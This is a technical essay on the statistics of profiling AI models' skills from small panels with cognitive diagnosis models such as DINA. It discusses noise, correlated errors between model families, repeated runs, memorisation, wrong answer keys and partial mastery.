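If we call a concept mastered when all three answers are right, this AI model masters about 36 of the 70, give or take 4. It also appears weak on about seven concepts, getting at most one question right on each. A developer might collect training data for those seven, but their low scores are noise.

Comparisons between AI models have the same problem. A second model with the same 0.8 chance would also master about 36 concepts, but the two profiles would differ on about 35 of the 70 if the models' mistakes were independent. Real models often fail the same hard questions, which would reduce the difference, but their profiles would then partly reflect which concepts happened to have hard questions.

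The three-out-of-three rule is only an illustration, not FinCDM's own criterion. GLM-4 answered about 132 of the 210 questions correctly. If its 40 mastered concepts accounted for 120 of those, it would have got only 12 of the other 90 right, about half as many as by guessing. The null case therefore doesn't explain FinCDM's counts, but it gives a sense of how uneven a profile can look without any real differences in skill.

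### The same data under DINA

If each question needs only its own concept, the 210 questions satisfy Gu and Xu's conditions on the Q-matrix, with exactly three per concept, the minimum. Dropping a question that every AI model passes or fails would therefore violate those conditions. In item response models, such questions push difficulty estimates towards infinity, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes that small samples make this more likely.

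Seventy concepts allow about 10²¹ profiles, so nobody could estimate how common each one is. If the analyst assumes that the concepts are independent, DINA splits into 70 small models, each with seven unknowns and 90 right-or-wrong answers. If half the panel has mastered a concept, a slip rate of 0.1 has a standard error of at least 0.08, the minimum calculated earlier for 15 masters.

The profiles would be unreliable even if the slip and guess rates were known. With a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.25 and even prior odds of mastery, answering all three questions correctly gives a 98% probability of mastery, and answering two correctly gives 63%. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore require three correct answers, as in the null case. With a threshold of 0.5, 91% of decisions would be correct, which means about six mistakes per 70-concept profile on average. Only about one AI model in 900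 would have a profile with no mistakes.

The analyst could assume that all the concepts depend on one general ability, instead of assuming that they are independent. An AI model's results on the other concepts would then help settle the unclear ones. This would probably improve accuracy, but the unclear decisions would follow the overall score, and the profile is supposed to provide information that the score doesn't.

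### *Beyond Scores*

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a slightly larger panel of 41 AI models and many more questions, 2,599 from three mathematics benchmarks. It profiled 35 abilities, of which 22 were areas of knowledge, such as number theory, and 13 were cognitive, such as finding errors. Its statistical model, a neural form of multidimensional item response theory, grades each ability on a scale from 0 to 1, so it has no slip or guess rates either.

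Unlike Kuang and colleagues, they tested their profiles on questions left out of the fit. For each benchmark, they estimated abilities from a random 90% of the questions and predicted answers to the remaining 10%, repeating this ten times. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a question the AI model answers correctly has a higher predicted probability of a correct answer than one it gets wrong. Each AI model's average AUC was between 0.80 and 0.89. When they estimated abilities on one benchmark and predicted answers on another, the average was between 0.77 and 0.86.

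Zhang and colleagues compare these figures with an AUC of 0.50 for overall accuracy and for a one-dimensional item response model. Those baselines could only score 0.50, because the researchers gave every unseen question the same difficulty, and a method with only one ability number then predicts the same chance of success on all of them.

A fairer baseline would use the panel's average pass rate for each type of question. As with SkillEval, a single profile shared by all the models could do quite well if some skills are easier for every model. A simple test is to predict one model's answers from another model's profile. If the AUC hardly falls, the individual profiles add little to the predictions.

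Because difficulty is fixed at 0.5 and more ability can never lower the predicted chance of success, an AI model with every ability above 0.5 is also predicted to do at least as well on a question that needs more abilities as on one that needs fewer. We would expect questions that need more abilities to be harder, so an AUC of 0.85 is surprisingly high. Arda and colleagues report that SkillEval, which estimated difficulty from each question's text, reached only 0.72 on unseen questions, though it used different benchmarks.

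The comparison between benchmarks is better evidence of stability, because each benchmark's ability estimates come from a separate set of questions. For the 19 abilities with more than ten questions in every benchmark, the estimates from different benchmarks had a median rank correlation of 0.66. However, the panel ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. Models that differ this much would rank similarly on almost any ability, so some of the correlation reflects overall strength. Subtracting each model's average across abilities before computing the correlation would remove much of this effect.

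Even with 2,599 questions, some of the other 16 abilities were barely tested. Four had at most five questions across the three benchmarks combined. Two more, constructing a procedure and carrying one out, had none, so their estimates never move from their starting values. Some mathematics questions almost certainly require carrying out a procedure, so the language model that labelled the questions probably missed many that do. Zhang and colleagues found that abilities with fewer than ten questions gave unstable results.

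### Studies that report intervals and resampling

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) has the most careful reporting for a small panel of models. Cacioli asked 33 AI models 1,500 multiple-choice questions, 250 in each of six subject groups, and recorded each model's stated confidence in its answers. The score is the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one. It doesn't measure skill mastery, but it still gives a profile with one number per model and subject group.

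Cacioli split the questions into random halves and calculated the scores from each. Across models, the overall scores from the two halves had a correlation of 0.87, but the median correlation for the shape of a model's six-subject profile was only 0.16. A test can therefore rank AI models reliably but give unreliable profiles, even with 250 questions per subject. One reason is that this score compares wrong answers with right ones, and the median model made only 20 mistakes in a subject.

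Cacioli also resampled the questions 1,000 times to compute an interval for each score. Half of the intervals were wider than 0.20, but a few differences were still clear. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.89 on applied and professional subjects (interval 0.79 to 0.96) and 0.49 on natural science (interval 0.47 to 0.50). Readers can use the intervals to pick out differences like this one and ignore the rest.

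Rerunning the same questions is a much weaker check. When Cacioli retested GLM-5 after three months, the ranking of its six subjects correlated at 0.77 with the earlier ranking on the questions common to both runs. This is only one AI model, but its profile looks far more stable than the split-half results suggest profiles generally are.

In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for weaknesses in one AI model at a time, without a panel of models. They sort a benchmark's questions into a tree of capabilities and use a binomial test on each branch to see whether accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold, excluding branches with too few questions. They then check the weaknesses on separate questions and test the method on simulated models with known weaknesses.

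Their test would find few weaknesses in FinCDM's data. With a threshold of 0.8 and a 5% significance level, it can detect a weakness from three questions only if the AI model fails all three. A model whose true accuracy on a concept is 0.4 does that 22% of the time, so the test would miss a weakness that serious 78% of the time. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for running many tests. With a Bonferroni correction for 70 concepts, even three failures out of three would not be significant.

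*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) profiles just 15 AI models on 18 scales, using 16,108 questions. A language model rates what each question demands on every scale, using written rubrics. Each AI model's ability is then estimated from how its success changes as the demands rise, independently of the other 14 models. Zhou and colleagues tested their predictions on new tasks and benchmarks, and *Nature* has since published the work, according to Microsoft's summary, *ADeLe*. The method avoids estimating difficulty from a small set of models, but its profiles depend on the rubrics and the language model's ratings.

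### What would make a small-panel profile believable

A study with three questions per concept can start by checking whether the answers to two of them predict the answer to the third. For the AI model with a 0.8 chance of answering any question correctly, the third answer is right 80% of the time, regardless of the first two. If an AI model has instead mastered half the concepts, with a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.25, its third answer is right 85% of the time after two right answers and 26% of the time after two wrong ones. Kuang and colleagues could run this check on their existing data, pooling the 70 concepts and allowing for how hard each question was for the other models.

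Readers also need to see the number of questions and right answers behind each mastery value. An AI model with a true accuracy of only 0.37 would get three questions out of three right one time in 20, so a perfect score on three questions still leaves a lot of uncertainty. Resampling the questions won't reveal this uncertainty, because every resample will also have a perfect score. With so few questions, the interval has to come from a binomial or Bayesian calculation. A study that reports slip and guess rates would need intervals for those too, either from resampling the AI models or from the parametric bootstrap described earlier.

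To get a baseline for the number of mastered concepts, the analyst can shuffle the concept labels among the questions, refit the DINA model and count again, many times. If GLM-4 still masters about 40 concepts with shuffled labels, the 40 in its real profile mean very little. Predictions on new questions should likewise have to beat a baseline that uses each AI model's overall ability and how hard each type of question is for the panel.

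Finally, the study should reword its questions. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 AI models on several wordings of the same questions. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the median model's result on the original wording differed from its result on most wordings for 4.7% of questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the figure was 15.3%. If these rates applied independently to each question, between 13% and 39% of three-question concepts would contain at least one such mismatch.

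## Whether AI models meet the assumptions of the DINA model

DINA assumes that respondents answer independently, that each either has a skill or lacks it, and that everyone with the required skills has the same chance of slipping on an item. Psychometricians made these assumptions with pupils in mind. A panel of AI models may not meet them, because it may include several near-copies of the same model, and some of the models may have seen the answers during training.

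### Models that share their errors

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On four-option questions from the HELM leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

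These figures overstate the problem for DINA. Unrelated models also get hard questions wrong, and DINA allows for that by giving those questions a higher slip rate or a lower guess rate. It rules out only links between two models' errors that question difficulty doesn't explain.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much of the correlation between AI models' errors remains after accounting for question difficulty. They fitted item response models to answers from the same two leaderboards. The errors looked strongly correlated when the fitted model assumed that all questions were equally difficult, but most of the correlation disappeared when it gave each question its own difficulty.

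But a fit can also hide shared errors. When Jo and colleagues fitted the model to OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors looked unrelated, and the correlation appeared only as they added other companies' models. If a panel contains only closely related models, their shared mistakes make the questions look hard. In DINA, such mistakes would raise an item's slip rate, and the fit would not show that the rate applied to only one family of models.

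Item estimates depend on which models are used to compute them. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) estimated the difficulty of 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 99 older models and again from 606 newer ones. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83, whereas sampling noise alone would have given a correlation of 0.97.

### How many independent models a panel is worth

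Suppose a panel of n models consists of families with m members each, and r is the correlation between relatives' errors on an item after allowing for its difficulty. The panel then gives about as much information about the item as this many unrelated models:

```
effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)
```

The table applies the formula to 30 models in six families of five. The last column gives the standard error of a slip rate of 0.1 if three whole families, or 15 models, have the required skills and we know which models they are.

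| Correlation r | Effective number of models | Standard error of slip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 17 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.17 |

We can estimate r from figures in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026). Across 12 families of openly available models, the median correlation was 0.71 within families and 0.50 between companies. Both figures include the effect of question difficulty. In the paper's statistical model, removing the part that all models share leaves (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.4. This estimate is rough because it covers all answers, not just those of masters, and because families differ. Some pairs of near-copies had a raw correlation above 0.98.

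Shared errors also make boundary estimates more common. If 15 independent masters each have a 10% chance of slipping, there is a 21% chance that none of them slips and the slip estimate is zero. If the 15 are three sets of identical models, the chance rises to 73%.

Redundancy reduces the effective sample size even more in large panels. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models included only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of base family and size. If each combination had 20 members and r were 0.4, the panel would provide as much information as about 116 unrelated models. Paquin and Jain consider the redundancy harmless for item estimates, and difficulties estimated from two random halves of the panel correlated at 0.99. But both halves contained models from the same families, so this check could not detect errors shared within a family. Splitting the panel by family would be a better test.

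An evaluator should therefore add models from new families before adding more from families already in the sample. When r is 0.5, adding one model to each of the six families raises the effective number from 10 to 10.3, while adding six unrelated models could raise it to 16. When bootstrapping, the evaluator should resample whole families, although six families will give only a rough interval.

### Running the same model many times

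Pupils normally take a test once, but an evaluator can give an AI model the same item as often as the budget allows. Overall scores usually change little between runs. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces a family of Arabic-centric models, reports three runs of each model on every benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The most variable benchmark, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, had only 100 questions.

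A model's answers to individual questions, which DINA uses, can be much less stable than its total score. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) describes four runs of a tool-using GPT-5.1 system on 200 questions about a geochemistry simulator. The standard deviation of the total score was 4.1 points, but the system answered 59% of the questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. Two runs with the same score could therefore produce different skill profiles.

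As with FinCDM's ten answers per question, repeated runs reduce this noise but not the uncertainty from having few questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first "prediction variance" and the second "data variance". *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives the variance of a score from N problems with R runs each:

```
variance of score = (B + W / R) / N
```

B is the variance between problems in the true chance of success, and W is the average variance between runs of the same problem. More runs shrink only the second term.

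The same limit applies to slip. If four masters answer an item ten times each, the 40 answers include correlated answers from the same model. With a correlation of 0.6 between runs, the formula for families gives an effective number of 40 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or 6.3 masters. Even infinitely many runs would raise this to only 4 / 0.6, or 6.7. An evaluator who entered the runs as 40 separate respondents would get a standard error 2.5 times too small. Runs also vary less than respondents do. In *CogGym* (2026), repeated answers from one model clustered around a single response and showed only a fraction of the variation between people.

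Repeated runs can, however, show what kind of failure a slip is. If a master fails an item in three runs out of ten, it has the skill but applies it unreliably. If it fails all ten, the cause is more likely to be a wrong answer key or a skill missing from the Q-matrix. Separating these cases requires more than one run per item, such as the ten that Kuang and colleagues averaged.

Near-duplicate items have the same weakness as repeated runs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that answers to paraphrased items, or to items that reward the same trick, stay related after accounting for ability. This holds even though no memory carries over between items. With slip and guess rates of 0.1 and a 50% prior probability of mastery, DINA would give a model that passes two algebra items a 99% probability of mastery. If the second item merely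 rewords the first and the model always gets both right or both wrong, the correct figure is 90%.

### What slips and guesses can mean

An AI model without a skill that an item requires can still pass the item by luck, by remembering the answer or by solving it another way. A model with the skill can fail because it refuses to answer, runs out of tokens or uses a format that the scoring program can't read. The answer key may also be wrong. The table shows how some of these causes would change the rates for a four-option item with a slip rate of 0.10 and a guess rate of 0.25.

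| Cause | Slip | Guess | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the problems below | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 40% of models have memorised the answer | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 40% of non-masters know another method that works 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| The scoring program fails to read 20% of answers | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| The answer key is wrong | 0.97 | 0.25 | −0.22 |

The last row assumes that masters choose the truly correct answer 90% of the time and that non-masters guess at random. Memorisation and another method produce almost the same estimates, so a high guess rate is not enough to tell which occurred.

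In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated parameters similar to slip and guess for 41,871 items. Their model gives each item a guessing rate and a "feasibility", the highest pass rate that very capable models can reach, so one minus feasibility corresponds to slip. They interpret unusually high guessing rates as a sign that items may have leaked into training data. Feasibility was lowest on TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, two sets of difficult science questions, and they attribute this to flawed questions.

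Both interpretations are plausible, but the panel had only 12 models, four of which were chosen for being weak. If those four answered four-option questions at random, at least three would be right on 5% of them, or about 700 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, even if none had leaked. Similarly, low feasibility could just mean that a question is too hard for the models tested. Zhou and colleagues checked that the estimates were stable when they retrained on subsets of the items, but they used the same 12 models each time.

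Guess rates seem to depend partly on the item. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares estimates for the same mathematics problems in different languages. Guess rates had an average rank correlation of 0.35 between languages. In a model without guess rates, the correlation for discrimination, which is how well a problem separates strong models from weak ones, was only 0.10, so discrimination may depend heavily on a problem's wording.

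The guess rate on a four-option question can be well below 0.25 because models often choose the same wrong answer. If 60% of non-masters choose the same wrong option and the rest choose at random among all four, the guess rate is 0.10. A prior centred on 0.25 would then be too high.

Memorisation can distort a skill profile more than lucky guessing because it can affect many questions at once. A model that guesses on three four-option algebra questions gets all three right only 1.6% of the time, but one that has memorised the benchmark always gets them right, and DINA will classify it as having the algebra skill. Adding questions from the same benchmark would only make this wrong classification look more certain, so the evaluator needs questions that were never published.

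Answer keys are wrong often enough to affect small suites. Paquin and Jain matched 5,984 MMLU questions to an earlier review of the benchmark, which had flagged 6.25% of them as containing errors. The flagged questions looked almost one standard deviation harder than the others. At an error rate of 6.25%, a suite of 20 MMLU questions would have a 72% chance of containing at least one with an error.

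Questions that every strong model fails are worth checking for flaws. In a small exploratory comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models failed the same six of 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models were often confident in the same wrong answers, which may reflect either shared misconceptions or flawed questions, and only someone who knows the subject can tell which.

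Unreadable answers are easier to handle. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) recorded them separately from wrong answers. An evaluator who does the same can correct the scoring program or run the item again. Refusals and answers that hit the token limit should also have their own labels, especially in safety evaluations, where a model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it.

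### Models that have partly mastered a skill

An AI model may solve 60% of algebra problems, which DINA can describe only as mastery with many slips or non-mastery with many lucky guesses. Shang, Erosheva and Xu (2021), in *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models*, replace the yes-or-no skill with a mastery score d between 0 and 1. In their version of DINA, the chance of passing an item is

```
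P(pass) = g + (1 − s − g) × (product of d over the required skills)
```

If every score is 0 or 1, this is ordinary DINA. With slip and guess rates of 0.1, an AI model that scores 0.6 in both algebra and geometry has a 58% chance of passing an item that needs only algebra and a 39% chance of passing one that needs both skills.

Ordinary DINA can be badly overconfident about such a model. On a test of ten algebra items, the model passes at least six 58% of the time and four or fewer 20% of the time. With a 50% prior probability of mastery, DINA gives at least a 98% probability of mastery in the first case and at least a 98% probability of non-mastery in the second. Two equally good sets of questions could therefore lead to opposite conclusions, each with near certainty.

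Shang and colleagues found that allowing for partial mastery fitted pupils' answers better than assuming all-or-nothing mastery on two well-known tests, one of fractions and one of English. It could also substantially change conclusions about what the pupils had mastered. In the fit to MATH Level 5, AI models classed as masters failed about half the time, which suggests that partial mastery may be common among AI models too.

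Allowing partial mastery does not always require more parameters. Shang and colleagues use a mean for each skill and a covariance matrix to describe how mastery scores vary across the population. That takes 14 numbers for four skills and 44 for eight, compared with 15 and 255 free profile shares in DINA. The individual scores are harder to estimate. With three items on a skill and slip and guess rates known to be 0.1, a model's mastery score can have a standard error of up to 0.36. With so few items, an evaluator may be able to say only that the model's score is probably above or below some level.

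A binary skill is still reasonable if most models solve either nearly all or nearly none of the problems that need it. It is also useful when the evaluator only needs to know whether a model exceeds a threshold. The evaluator should then state the threshold in advance, because DINA puts the dividing line wherever it best fits the panel.

### Skills that AI models may not use

An AI model may solve an item without the skills the Q-matrix lists for that item. Different models may also use different methods on the same item, but DINA applies the same Q-matrix row to all of them.

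Zhang and colleagues tested whether an AI model's written reasoning could show which skills each of the 11 fraction problems described earlier requires. The four language models solved the problems step by step and tagged each step with one of the four skills. The Q-matrix listed a skill as required for a problem if at least one step was tagged with it. These matrices matched the experts' on 81% of entries. When the same models wrote a Q-matrix without solving the problems, 88% of entries matched.

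Matrices from written reasoning were also less stable, with 41% of their entries changing at least once over 100 repetitions, compared with 25% for matrices written directly. Wrong answers do not explain this, because three of the four models solved at least 98% of the problems. Sometimes a model carried out an operation but tagged the step with a different skill. In other cases, the experts had assigned a skill to a type of problem even though the numbers in a particular problem did not require it.

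Agreement with experts may be the wrong standard, however. One Q-matrix based on reasoning agreed with only 82% of the experts' entries but fitted the answers of 536 pupils as well as the experts' matrix did under DINA. Even so, the two matrices gave the same profile to only 64% of the pupils under the more general G-DINA model.

The study did not test how well any Q-matrix fits the answers of AI models, which an AI evaluator needs to know. Written reasoning may also differ from the process that produces a model's answer. But a Q-matrix can be useful without describing that process, as long as it predicts which items a model will pass together. An evaluator can check this on held-out answers.

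Skills with different names may also be hard to separate. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates from the results of 4,576 models that six leaderboard benchmarks contain only about 1.7 independent signals. Paquin and Jain found a correlation of 0.965 between ability on MMLU's science and mathematics questions and ability on the rest. If abilities follow a bell curve and models above the median on each ability count as having that skill, only 8% of models would have exactly one of the two skills. In a panel of 30, all the evidence for telling the skills apart would come from two or three models.

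These correlations partly reflect the very wide range of model sizes in the panels, and a few models have uneven abilities. Qwen2-72B, for example, was much better at science and mathematics than its other results suggested. But an apparent skill can also reflect which family a model belongs to. When Jo and colleagues added a second ability to their fit of the Hugging Face data, it separated models by developer and family rather than by the type of question they were good at.

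An item may also work differently for different model families. Paquin and Jain compared Llama models with models of similar overall ability from three other families. Depending on the family, 30% to 45% of MMLU questions showed a moderate or large difference in pass rates. Skill profiles could explain some of these differences, but where a difference remains, one slip rate and one guess rate cannot describe the item for every family.

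### Which problems more data would cure

More data reduces random error, but it helps only if the new data contains the missing information. The table sorts the problems on that basis.

| Problem | Would more data cure it? | What to add or change |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives share errors | Yes | Models from other families |
| Answers vary between runs | Yes | More runs of each item |
| Models pass by luck | Mostly | More items for each skill |
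| Two skills usually occur together | Only if some models have just one of them | Models with uneven skills |
| Models have memorised answers | No | New, unpublished items |
| The answer key is wrong | No | A corrected key |
| The scoring program misreads answers | No | A better scoring program |
| Models have partly mastered a skill | No | Graded mastery scores |
| The Q-matrix lists the wrong skills | No, but more data can help reveal it | Revised labels, tested on held-out answers |

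For the problems marked "no", a larger panel would give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Several of these problems are easier to fix in a small evaluation, because with 30 AI models and 20 tasks, a person can read every failure and check whether the model, the scoring program or the answer key was at fault.
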